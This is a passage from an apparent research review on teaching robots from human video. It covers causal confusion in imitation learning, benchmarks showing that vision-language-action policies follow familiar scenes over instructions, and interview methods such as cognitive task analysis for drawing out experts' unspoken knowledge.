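Their method first describes each observation as a list of separate factors, such as the pedestrian and the light. It then trains a single network to act with any combination of these factors hidden. Two factors give four combinations, each representing a different guess about what the expert responds to, and the method must then find the right one.

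If an expert is available, the software looks for situations where the guesses lead to the most different actions. For the car, that could be a pedestrian in the road while the light is off. The expert says what to do, and the software favours the guesses that predicted those answers. If no expert is available, the software tries out policies based on different guesses and compares the total reward each one earns. The 30 factors used for Pong give about a billion combinations, so the software estimates how much each factor helps instead of trying every combination.

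This worked well on the two control tasks, where DAgger needed hundreds of answers on one and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, asking the expert didn't help, but trying policies and comparing their rewards did. The method also depends on a good list of factors, because if one number mixes the pedestrian with the light, hiding it removes both. De Haan and colleagues tested the method only in fairly simple simulations.

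Passive video allows neither DAgger nor targeted intervention. The worker has finished the job by the time training starts, so nobody can answer questions about situations the robot gets into later. The footage also contains no reward for actions the worker didn't take. A company could hire another electrician to watch the robot and answer questions, but it would be collecting a new kind of data. Even an expert may struggle to say what a gripper should do with a wire that has slipped halfway out of its jaws, because a person's hand would rarely get into that position.

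Engineers can still correct a known shortcut in recorded data. Wen and colleagues trained their policies to discard information about the previous action unless it helped to predict the next one, which required no new demonstrations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book out sideways or upwards, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each method appeared more often with one background colour, and the robot tended to choose its method by the colour. It succeeded in 44 per cent of trials, and in 84 per cent after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data.

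Collectors could also vary the conditions they record. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues set the conditions at the start of each demonstration and then let the expert work without interruption. Statistical tests show which parts of the observation might have influenced the expert, and the software hides the rest. They tested this only on two simple simulated systems, but a company filming electricians could do something similar. It could use a device to make some of the meters read 230 volts while the circuit is safely dead, so that the footage includes electricians stopping because of the reading.

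### Correcting a robot while it works

Recent work has returned to using an expert's corrections, but with less effort. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave a large robot policy unchanged and train a small network to correct it. A person watches the robot and takes over when something goes wrong. The small network then learns the difference between the person's action and the one the large policy was about to take.

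It is a mistake to give the small network the action that it has to correct. Suppose the large policy is about to move the gripper 5 centimetres and the operator moves it 3, so the correct adjustment is −2. If the small network receives the 5 as an input, it can predict the operator's whole movement from the image and subtract 5. When the robot adds this adjustment to the original action, the two 5s cancel out, leaving only the small network's prediction.

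Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction in this way is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. A powerful network with enough data could still learn the whole action, but a small network trained on a few corrections probably can't, and it also discards what the large policy already knew. To avoid this, the researchers hide the planned action from the small network and show it only the size of the planned movement.

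In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the original policy succeeded in 57.5 per cent of trials. Adding a correction network that received the planned action as input reduced this to 40 per cent, while a network without that input raised it to 95 per cent. On a real robot pushing plugs into sockets, two hours of human corrections raised success from 10 to 53 per cent. A version of DAgger in which the operator takes over reached 20 per cent with the same amount of human time. Each real-robot figure comes from only 30 trials.

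This fixes one form of causal confusion, but Guo and colleagues describe the whole family of problems as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". Asking an expert is a general remedy, but it is expensive. Otherwise, each known case has needed its own remedy, and nobody has shown that a remedy for one case works on another. Newer cases include VLAs that follow the look of a scene instead of the instruction, and some newer remedies ask people to mark what matters or record where they look.

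The corrections also record the robot's mistakes and how a person responds to them, which ordinary video of skilled work does not. For example, an operator may take over because a plug is about to go in off-centre.

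## Do current robots follow the goal or the familiar scene?

One way to check whether a robot has learned a person's goal is to change the scene so that the person's movements no longer work but the goal still makes sense. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this idea in *The Imitator Game*. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then has to do the same task in its own scene without being told how much the scene has changed.

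The benchmark has four levels. Suppose the person in the video makes tea with a tea bag. At L0, the robot has the same objects in the same places, so copying the movement would work. At L1, the tea bag is somewhere else. At L2, the robot has loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag. At L3, it has only matcha powder, which it has to mix rather than steep.

Zhou and colleagues collected more than 20,000 pairs of human and robot recordings, about half of them with a simulated robot. The pairs cover about 50 tasks from homes, shops, restaurants, warehouses, hospitals and laboratories. The researchers trained nine models in 15 versions. Some models received the human video, while the VLAs received a detailed written caption of its goal, layout and steps.

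In simulation, software checked whether the robot had finished the task. For real robots, ten volunteers judged the results. They saw the human video beside two robots' attempts at the same task, without knowing which models or which level they were seeing. They marked each attempt as a success, a partial success or a failure, scored it from 0 to 10, and chose the better of the two.

This table gives the average success of the four models that ran on real robots:

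| Level | Robot's scene | Practised tasks | New tasks, 10 demonstrations | New tasks, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Same objects and layout | 54% | 42% | 21% |
| L1 | Same objects, moved | 55% | 42% | 21% |
| L2 | Different object of the same kind | 54% | 39% | 17% |
| L3 | Object that works differently | 39% | 29% | 22% |

The models did poorly on new tasks without demonstrations, succeeding at most 13 per cent of the time in simulation. Ten demonstrations of each new task raised the success rate of GR00T N1.6 from 3 to 67 per cent and that of XSkill, a model that receives the video, from 10 to 73 per cent. With the same ten demonstrations but no earlier training on the paired recordings, GR00T N1.6 reached only 21 per cent and XSkill 35 per cent.

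Video worked better than captions on real robots. With more training tasks, the three models that received the video improved on new tasks, and the best succeeded on 33 per cent of them. π0.5, which received captions, stayed at about 4 per cent. But many of its failures involved a shaking arm or a gripper that closed too early, so they don't show that the captions left out the goal. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded on 9 per cent of new tasks, while the video model that was best at practised tasks succeeded on 2 per cent.

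### Is the hardest level a test of intent?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the drop at L3 that robots struggle to reach the same goal with an object that works differently. But to show that it understood the goal, a robot would have to choose and use a substitute it had never practised with. In the first two columns of scores, the robots had trained on demonstrations with the substitute, 50 for each practised task and ten for each new one. A policy could learn to mix matcha as an ordinary task, without connecting it to the person steeping tea.

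The last column is a better test, and it has no drop at L3, though scores are so low at every level that a drop might not be visible. Part of the drop in the other columns is probably because the substitutes differ in weight, shape and grip, which makes them harder to handle. For example, when a model moved a remote control into a substitute container, it sometimes let go too early or didn't lift the remote high enough. In simulation, where substitutes were easier to handle, success on practised tasks was 62 per cent at L0 and 63 per cent at L3.

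Training on more tasks improved success at L3 but did not close the gap with L0. Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 45 raised success on new tasks with ten demonstrations from 23 to 36 per cent at L3 and from 34 to 48 per cent at L0.

The benchmark also tests only the goal, one of the four parts of intent. It has no L3 version of pouring medicine or laboratory chemicals, because substitutions could be dangerous. An expert would know which substitutions were safe, so a test of constraints would be most useful for these tasks.

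Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models used the human video at all. In simulation, they replaced it with a video of an unrelated task and left the robot's scene unchanged. One model's success rate at the original task fell from 67 per cent to zero. Another's fell from 81 to 30 per cent, so it clearly used the video, but when it still did the original task, the objects in front of the robot seem to have been enough to determine what it did.

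### When the instruction adds nothing

A written instruction is the usual way to give a VLA its goal. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one VLA with instructions and another without them, then tested both on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. The first succeeded in 47.8 per cent of trials and the second in 44.6 per cent. This shows that the first VLA barely needed its instructions, though it may still have used them.

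The explanation is that each scene in the training data nearly always came with the same task. Lian and colleagues express this with a limit from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here ℓ is the instruction, a is the action and v is what the robot sees. The left-hand side measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other beyond what the scene already shows, and the right-hand side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the scene.

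In the earlier two-wire example, 70 of 100 identical-looking boxes belonged to socket jobs and 30 to lamp jobs. Looking at the box leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, so the instruction is very useful. If every socket box were white and every lamp box grey, the uncertainty would be zero, and a policy could choose the right wire every time from the colour of the box. The training loss would not favour a policy that uses the instruction over one that uses the colour. This is a form of causal confusion, with the colour of the box in place of the brake light.

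In three of the four task groups in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, each scene goes with one task, and a VLA trained without instructions succeeded 86 to 99.6 per cent of the time. In the fourth group, ten tasks share a scene, and a VLA trained this way succeeded only 9.8 per cent of the time, about what it would get by guessing. A VLA trained with instructions reached 97.4 per cent on that group, so VLAs can learn to use instructions when the scene alone doesn't identify the task.

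### Asking for something else

In February 2026, Fang, Feng and colleagues, in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested how VLAs respond to an unfamiliar request in a familiar scene. They wrote 50 new tasks for scenes from LIBERO, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background, and gave them to policies already trained on LIBERO with instructions. They measured how often the robot did the new task and how often it did the old one instead.

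| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some of the new tasks were hard because they involved objects that the policies had never handled. But difficulty alone wouldn't make a robot carry out the old task so competently. Fang and colleagues also removed the old task's object from one group of scenes. With the same new instructions, average success rose from 20 to 40 per cent. The robots had been able to do more of the new tasks, but the familiar object had led them to do the old one instead.

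The same thing happened on a real robot. The researchers gave π0.5 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, but only one for each outer cup. When they asked for an outer cup, the robot reached for the correct one in 20 per cent of trials on one side and 30 per cent on the other.

### Instructions that trigger old movements

A policy can also respond to an instruction without working out what the instruction requires in the current scene. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, September 2026) ran 381 tests on a version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, changing either the instruction or the positions of objects. In 69 per cent of the tests, the robot repeated the original task, did another task from its training, or mixed familiar movements. It did what the new situation required, or nearly did, in 27 per cent. GR00T N1.7 repeated familiar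 behaviour in 73 per cent of the same tests and did roughly the right thing in 14 per cent.

In one test, Chen and colleagues asked π0.5 to put a plate on a cabinet. It put a bowl there instead, with a clean grasp and much the same path as in its training. Changing the instruction sometimes made the policy perform a different task it had practised, so language had some effect. The policy also used the camera: when the researchers moved an object by 10 centimetres, the arm usually followed it. But in all nine tests where they also swapped two objects, the arm followed whichever one now stood near the requested object's old place.

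The researchers then had the robot work on one task while they replaced the policy's internal representation of the scene and instruction with one from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 trials without the replacement. The robot never completed the other task, so this representation seems to influence where the arm goes but isn't enough for the robot to complete the task.

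*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) separated the effect of the scene from that of the instruction by leaving a familiar scene unchanged and asking six VLAs for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA were following the scene, and nearly always went to the place where its original task began. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 had learned to associate the object's name with a place, and usually went to where the object had been during training, although it was now somewhere else.

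π0.5 had more information about the object than its movements suggested. Inside the network, the object's name was strongly linked to the part of the image that showed the object in its new position. Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction could affect the action. Before they did so, the robot reached for the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. When they blocked the route through the image, this fell to zero. When they blocked the direct route from the instruction to the action, it rose to 64. The direct route had been pulling the arm back to the old place.

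In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials even without the direct route. A test in familiar scenes would not have shown the conflict, because there both routes lead to the same place.

A policy can contain the right information about a goal but base its actions on something else. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) looks for this problem in π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two models that also learn to predict how a scene will change. If the problem is common, a robot might learn a good deal about people's goals from video without using that knowledge to choose its actions.

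### Attempts to fix it

Fang and colleagues found a way to strengthen the effect of the instruction while the robot is working. A second policy, or the same one with the instruction removed, predicts an action from the image alone. The robot then performs

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

where a₀ is the action predicted without the instruction, a₁ is the action predicted with it, and ω is larger than 1. Suppose the familiar object is straight ahead and the requested one is to the right. If the policy predicts no sideways movement without the instruction and 4 centimetres with it, setting ω to 1.5 makes the arm move 6 centimetres to the right. With a separately trained second policy, this raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent.

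This method can backfire if the instruction itself triggers an old movement, because it strengthens that effect too. Zhang and colleagues found that the version that reuses the same policy lowered success on ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7 to 87.7 per cent. After they moved a can of soup, it also reduced the robot's reaches for the can from 21 to 5 in 50 trials.

Zhang and colleagues' method strengthens the effect the instruction has through the image and removes its direct effect. Across three groups of tasks with moved objects, this raised π0.5's success rate from 31.7 to 44.7 per cent, while success on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, to 95.2 per cent. The method didn't help the robot reach a bottle of barbecue sauce, because the network hadn't clearly linked the name to the bottle.

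Lian and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Their method rewards the policy when its planned action makes the instruction easier to guess than the scene alone does. This reward is

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

On the 24 tabletop tasks, the success rate rose from 47.8 to 52.6 per cent. On a vegetable-picking task with a real robot, it rose from 59 to 81 per cent. But the method works only when the scene leaves some doubt about the instruction. Otherwise the second term is zero and the reward can't rise above zero, whatever the policy does. Lian and colleagues see data that pairs the same scene with several tasks as the more fundamental solution.

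Another approach makes the scene a less reliable clue to the task during training. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) train a small network to identify the task from the policy's visual features, and train the visual part of the policy to make this difficult. They report that the method often eliminates visual shortcuts.

They also found that the training data aren't the only cause. They trained several VLAs on two tasks, each recorded from its own camera angle, then swapped the angles. SmolVLA never chose its task by the camera angle, although it is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. It generally did worse when they replaced its vision-language model, including with one that does better on general benchmarks. But when Zhang and colleagues asked SmolVLA for a different object, it followed the scene in 167 of 200 trials, so a model that resists one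 misleading cue evidently won't necessarily resist others.

The largest gains came from changing the training examples. Chen and colleagues trained policies on pairs of scenes in which the same instruction required different movements, using both scenes in a pair at the same time. In simulation, they made many of these pairs by mirroring a scene and its demonstration. When they swapped the positions of objects, π0.5 succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36 per cent after ordinary training.

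In tests on a real robot, a policy trained on 400 demonstrations in one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. A policy trained on the same number of demonstrations across four layouts succeeded in 30, or 35 when it also trained on matched pairs. Since the amount of data was the same, the improvement came from the variety and the pairing. In simulation, by contrast, training on all the original LIBERO demonstrations instead of a quarter of them still left a gap of at least 34 points between familiar situations and those that needed a different action.

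A few demonstrations are sometimes enough for a robot to learn a task. Fang and colleagues tested the policy π0.5 on four real-robot tasks that it had little training on. It succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of these tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two of each. Adding their run-time method raised these figures to 8, 20 and 30.

A policy learns only the distinctions it needs to fit its training data. In one group of Chen and colleagues' tasks, every instruction was about a bowl. The new training data varied the location of the bowl's destination but never the object to pick up. After this training, when the researchers asked for a new destination, the robot mistakenly carried out the original placement in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 29 without the new training. When they named a different object, the robot still picked up the bowl.

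### What this means for learning from human video

Apart from the Imitator Game, these tests use robot demonstrations, and most take place in simulation, so they provide only indirect evidence about first-person video. The same problem should arise whenever the place alone is enough to identify the task, as it often will be in factory footage. A worker who packs aprons at the same table all day provides thousands of examples in which the table, the aprons and the goal always appear together. Home video may be better because people cook, clean and repair things in the same kitchen. Collectors could also ask workers to do different jobs at the same bench.

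Most of the failures also come from policies that had trained further on a narrow set of tasks. Broad pretraining may prevent some of them, just as it helped robots use human video. In Fang and colleagues' real-robot tests, π0.5 picked up a cube in 50 per cent of trials and a toy basketball in 60 per cent, although neither object had appeared in its final stage of training. In four of its five failures with the cube, it did the familiar task instead.

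It is still unclear how far the newest models have overcome the problem. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, but not the newer π0.7 and GR00T 2, which have had more varied training. The newer models' success rates on ordinary tasks can't show whether they follow the goal, because π0.5 completes nearly 97 per cent of LIBERO's ordinary tasks and still fails when the request changes.

For the electrician, the most useful training pair would be two recordings with the same instruction, "replace the socket", that call for different actions because the meter reads zero in one and 230 volts in the other. The policy would also need an image sharp enough to read the display, so that it could tell the two cases apart. When Chen and colleagues mirrored some scenes from front to back, the mirrored scenes needed different movements but looked too much like the originals, and success on the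 ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent.

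## Can experts explain what the video leaves out?

An engineer can ask electricians what they would do if the tester showed 230 volts. Most electricians would say that they would leave the wires alone, find the right switch and test again. Asking takes ten seconds and provides information that is missing from a thousand recordings of dead circuits.

Other questions about the same job are harder to answer. An electrician asked how tight a terminal screw should be may only be able to say "until it feels firm". When describing the whole job from memory, they may leave out a check they make in every box. People can also be confident about why they did something and be wrong.

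### Why practice makes knowledge hard to report

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. We can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how we recognise it. *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference* (Lamazzi, Gangemi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to repair and assembly work. What an expert leaves unsaid includes bodily skill, such as how hard to press or when a part is properly aligned, and knowledge the expert takes for granted. "Tighten the screws", for instance, assumes a screwdriver that fits them. An expert can usually name the screwdriver when asked, but may be unable to describe how hard to press.

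Psychologists attribute many of these gaps to automaticity, meaning that practised actions come to need little conscious attention. An apprentice testing a terminal has to remember each step and could recite them all. After years of practice, the steps run together and the electrician thinks about something else while doing them. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) argue in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* that experts leave out steps for this reason, and that decisions can become automatic in the same way. An electrician might glance at the plastic around every terminal for signs of heat and never mention it, because they no longer notice themselves looking.

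### How a structured interview works

Cognitive task analysis is a set of interview and observation methods for drawing out this kind of knowledge. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) divides it into three phases. Researchers first interview experts or watch them work, then search the transcripts for the cues, strategies and decisions behind each step. Finally, they put the results into a form other people can use, such as a table of a job's difficult parts, the common errors in each, and the signs experts look for.

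The interviews can be quite systematic. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) separately interviewed six trauma surgeons about cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. They asked each surgeon about the goal, the equipment, the actions, the standard for success, and when not to perform the operation. For every decision, they asked which conditions would lead to each alternative. They sent each surgeon a written version to correct, then merged the six versions into one and sent it to all six to correct again.

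Those questions cover much of what a head camera misses, including the constraints on the work and the circumstances in which it should stop. But they ask about the operation in general, and people often remember more about a particular day. The critical decision method therefore starts from a real event. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 while studying the commanders of firefighting crews. It extends an older method, whose steps the US health research agency AHRQ lists in *Critical Incident Technique*. With an electrician, the interview might go like this:

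1. The electrician chooses a job that did not go as usual, such as one where a box still had power after they had switched off the supply.
2. The electrician tells the story from beginning to end.
3. The interviewer draws up a timeline of what happened and of what the electrician noticed and thought at each point.
4. The interviewer picks out the moments at which the electrician could have done something else.
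5. For each of these moments, the interviewer asks what the electrician saw or heard, which other options they considered, and what would have changed their mind.

This method is useful for filling the gaps in video because it focuses on unusual events. A short recording will probably include no live circuits, but an electrician with twenty years of experience may remember several, and an interviewer can ask about all of them in an afternoon.

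### How much do experts leave out?

Several small studies have tried to measure the difference between what surgeons say unprompted and what they say in a structured interview. Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to junior doctors who were only watching. The surgeons were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards they described the procedure again from memory and tried to add anything they had missed. An interviewer then went through the films and asked each surgeon about their decisions.

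From these interviews, the researchers drew up a list of 26 essential steps and a second list of decisions. They compared both lists with what the surgeons had said while teaching:

| | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Described the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The hospital department had recognised all three surgeons as outstanding teachers, and the surgeons knew that the researchers were studying them. Even so, the most thorough of them left out more than half of the decisions. One decision on the list is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A camera wouldn't record the force, and the soundtrack wouldn't include the limit unless the surgeon mentioned it.

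In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), Sullivan and a partly different team filmed three experts teaching the cricothyrotomy. They recruited three more surgeons for interviews, so that their full list of what the procedure involves did not depend only on the experts they were testing. The list had 46 items: 14 of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and five decisions. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to do an action only 13 per cent of the time.

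The same experts were then interviewed. They described 44 per cent of the 46 items without prompting and 66 per cent with it. A good interviewer recovered a lot, but about a third of the items were still missing. The experts may have known some of these but been unable to recall them, while others may reflect differences in how surgeons work.

*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to explain how to place a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged section of artery. Four trauma surgeons described the procedure from memory, and five described it with visual aids and surgical instruments to hand. The researchers interviewed one more surgeon, chosen at random, using cognitive task analysis. The surgeons who worked from memory left out nearly 70 per cent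 of the necessary decisions. Having the instruments helped surgeons describe the steps more completely. The interview produced a description about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the others, but because there was only one interview, much of the difference could be due to that particular surgeon.

These percentages are rough. The first two studies measured only three experts each. The cricothyrotomy list had only five decisions, so naming one more would change an expert's score by 20 percentage points. The three research teams also overlapped, so their results aren't fully independent.

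A more serious problem is that the full lists came from interviews too. Sullivan and colleagues looked for an established list of the steps and decisions in a colonoscopy and couldn't find one. The studies show that experts say much more when questioned closely. They can't show that the extra decisions guide what surgeons do, or that the lists are complete.

Tests of training provide some evidence that the extra material is useful. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to learn the cricothyrotomy from either the usual lesson or one based on their interviews with surgeons. Surgeons who didn't know which lesson each learner had taken then watched them perform the procedure on a model. Learners who took the interview-based lesson averaged 17.75 out of 19, compared with 15.14 for the others. They also rated their confidence in recognising when not to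 operate at 9.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.1. However, one of the interviewed surgeons taught the new lesson and someone else taught the usual one, so the teacher may account for part of the difference.

Interviews about real emergencies can also be used in training. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes a children's hospital programme that used them to teach doctors to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Militello reports that the doctors got better at recognising it and that patients did better too.

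### Using video to prompt the expert

Video can help with the interview itself. Dias, Zenati and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery*, filmed one coronary bypass operation with two GoPro cameras, from the patient's arrival to their departure. They cut the film into 14 clips, one for each step of the operation, and showed them individually to nine experts: three surgeons, three anaesthesiologists, and three perfusionists, who run the machine that takes over from the heart and lungs.

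After every clip, the interviewer asked which decisions the expert had to make during that step and what they considered when making them. The interviewer also asked which communications were critical, what problems could occur, and how the expert prevented or solved them. The nine interviews lasted about 16 hours in total and produced 137 items: 33 decisions, 23 critical communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies.

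Many of these items wouldn't show in a film of one successful operation. One is the decision whether to cancel the surgery if someone punctures an artery while placing a line into a vein. Another is very similar to the electrician's decision about the meter. Before connecting the patient to the machine, the team gives a drug that stops the blood from clotting and tests how long the blood takes to clot. The experts listed the range of results that makes it safe to go on as a decision, and going on too early as a pitfall. If the result was fine, a film would show only the team carrying on.

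Video can prompt an expert to state something that the video doesn't contain. Asking what could go wrong draws out most of this information, because the question is about events that didn't happen during filming. Suppose an interviewer shows an electrician ten seconds of video of probes on terminals and asks what could go wrong. The electrician might reply that a broken lead also makes the meter read zero, so they always try the meter first on a circuit they know is live. Without that explanation, a robot might learn to trust every zero reading.

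The interviewer asked the experts about their own usual decisions, so the answers describe how such operations generally go, not what the people in the film were thinking. Dias and colleagues also kept everything that anyone mentioned. All nine experts raised the decision about when to take the patient off the machine, but some items came from only one person. There was no comparison group interviewed without video, so the study can't show how many of the 137 items the experts would have remembered anyway. The shunt study gives some reason to think prompts of this kind help, since the surgeons with instruments in front of them described the steps more fully.

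### Are the explanations true?

An expert who explains an action may be remembering the reason for it or working out a plausible one. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often do the second without realising it. In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have had an effect.

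Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour largely from general ideas about why people act. In several of their experiments, outsiders who only read a description of the situation guessed the same reasons that the participants gave. If experts do this too, interviewing them about a recording adds less than it seems to. They would be interpreting the recording much as any well-informed viewer would, or as a vision-language model does when it labels clips with likely intentions.

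K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on what the researcher asks and when. People can accurately report what they are paying attention to, or were a moment ago. A shopper who never paid attention to the position of the stockings has no memory of it to report, so asking for reasons invites a guess. Ericsson and Simon also found that thinking aloud may slow people down but otherwise changes their thinking very little, as long as nobody asks them to explain themselves.

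On this view, an interviewer should ask the electrician "What were you looking at?" before "Why did you stop?", and should ask soon after the job. The critical decision method partly follows this advice, because its timeline starts with what the person noticed. But the events may be years old, and some of the questions require the person to predict what would have changed their mind.

Automaticity makes this problem worse. Sullivan and colleagues write that experts have lost access to the decisions they make while working, and then report that interviews recovered those decisions. Both can be true if a specific question prompts recall, just as someone may remember a phone number only with a keypad in front of them. Or the surgeons may have watched themselves on film and worked out what a sensible surgeon would have been deciding. The omission studies count an item the same way whether the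 expert remembered it or inferred it, so they can't show which happened.

An expert's stated reason can be useful to a robot even if it isn't what guided the expert. "Don't touch the wires if the meter shows a voltage" is a good rule even if the electrician who states it was acting from habit. But what guided the expert matters a great deal when the robot has to know which cue to use. A baker might say that they take bread out when the crust is the right colour, even though the smell prompts them to look. A robot that relied only on colour could then fail with a darker flour.

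Collectors can check a stated reason by changing the conditions. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position because they knew that the stockings were identical. A company could use a rigged meter to test whether the electrician stops at 230 volts. If so, the explanation and the behaviour support each other, and the explanation can help narrow down the many goals that would fit the behaviour alone.

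### Finding the moments worth asking about

Interviews take a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on the colonoscopy, and they cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise. One analysis can serve every recording of the same task, but at 30 hours each, the 6,000 or more tasks in EgoScale's video would still take at least 180,000 hours, or roughly a hundred working years. Many of those tasks are simple and would take far less time, but researchers still have good reason to automate what they can.

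Two papers from July 2026 on electrical maintenance use software to find the moments when an expert does something distinctive. Sakai, Cao and Kimura (2026), in *Anomalous Frame Detection by Grouping Frame Similarities between Two Videos*, point out that interviewers can't ask about habits that neither they nor the expert have noticed. They therefore compare two first-person videos of the same job on an electrical distribution board, one recorded by a worker following the manual exactly and the other by an expert working as usual.

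The software writes a short description of every frame, then turns each description into a list of numbers to measure how similar any two are. Comparing descriptions is less sensitive to camera angle and lighting than comparing the images directly. For every frame of the expert's video, the software finds the most similar frame in the manual video. Suppose these matches have an average similarity of 0.8. If the expert opens an outlet box that the manual never mentions, the best match for those frames might be only 0.4, and the software marks them. It can also run the comparison in the other direction to find steps in the manual that the expert skipped.

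In a simulation of the job that included 11 types of action not in the manual, the method found 66.9 per cent of what it was looking for. Sakai and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that someone has already said whether the expert added or skipped a step.

An expert may also perform the same action as the manual but on a different object, such as switching off another distribution board because of what it supplies. *Anomalous Frame Detection Using VLM-Based Description Comparison for Extracting Expert-Specific Actions* (Sakai and Yokoyama, 2026) extends the method to these cases. The new method divides each video into stretches in which the scene stays much the same, then compares the stretches directly. Across 27 simulated tasks, it found 65 per cent of the distinctive actions, up from 59 per cent with the earlier method, and 61 per cent of the scenes that might reflect a decision,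 up from 33 per cent.

The software finds when the expert departed from the manual but not why. In one example, the expert skips a check that the door is closed. This could be good judgment, because the check is unnecessary in that room, or carelessness, and the frames would look the same. The method also finds nothing when the expert follows the manual. If both workers test the terminals and read zero, their videos match, so the software doesn't mark the moment when the expert was ready to stop.

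These methods could work well with interviews. The software could choose thirty seconds from a day of footage, and an interviewer could play them to the expert and ask the questions that Dias and colleagues used. An expert who had never noticed opening the outlet box would see themselves doing it. They might still be guessing at the reason, but they would at least be explaining a real habit.

### Filling in what nobody said

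Language models can supply some unspoken knowledge without asking anyone. Lamazzi and colleagues tested this on three iFixit repair videos, in which people replace a phone battery, a phone screen and a games console speaker. They first had a model list the steps, tools and parts mentioned in the video or its transcript. They then prompted it to infer what else must have been present by considering which objects and conditions each action requires, breaking the action into smaller movements, and naming the tools people normally use for them. The model also had to justify each addition and state how confident it was.

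In one transcript, the repairer says to lay a bracket back over some connectors. The model added tweezers, on the grounds that people usually handle such small parts with them. The video shows the repairer using tweezers. Models that worked only from transcripts initially found between 57 and 81 per cent of the tools that human experts had marked, and the second prompt raised this to at least 91 per cent. None of the models added a tool or part that the experts considered wrong. The cheapest commercial model cost about five dollars per hour of video.

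This works because the missing tools are common knowledge among people who repair phones. The model was trained on many descriptions of similar repairs, so it can fill in what a speaker takes for granted. It has no similar way to learn how hard this repairer pressed, or why they chose one method over another. The model also generated its own justifications, and nobody asked the repairers whether they agreed. It did add warnings and finer instructions, such as lining up the bracket's screw holes, but Lamazzi and colleagues didn't measure how good these were, leaving that for a study in which people try to follow the instructions.

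They also plan a system that would watch an expert at work, detect when something important has gone unsaid, and ask about it immediately. This would fit Ericsson and Simon's advice to ask while the memory is fresh, but answering questions may change how the expert works.

### Letting a beginner ask the questions

Experts also say more when somebody else is doing the work badly. For *Ego-EXTRA*, Ragusa, Mazzamuto and colleagues (2025) recorded 50 hours of conversation between 33 trainees and four experts in a bicycle workshop, a kitchen, a bakery and an assembly area. The trainee did the job wearing camera glasses, while the expert watched the trainee's view on a laptop in another room and spoke to the trainee through earbuds.

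In about a quarter of the videos, the experts talked freely, gave instructions and corrected mistakes. In the rest, they answered questions and otherwise spoke only if the trainee was about to make a mistake or do something dangerous. The conversations averaged about seven turns a minute. Trainees asked which wheel to take off, or whether they could leave a sauce for a moment. An experienced cook might not think to mention stirring the sauce, but will correct a beginner who stops.

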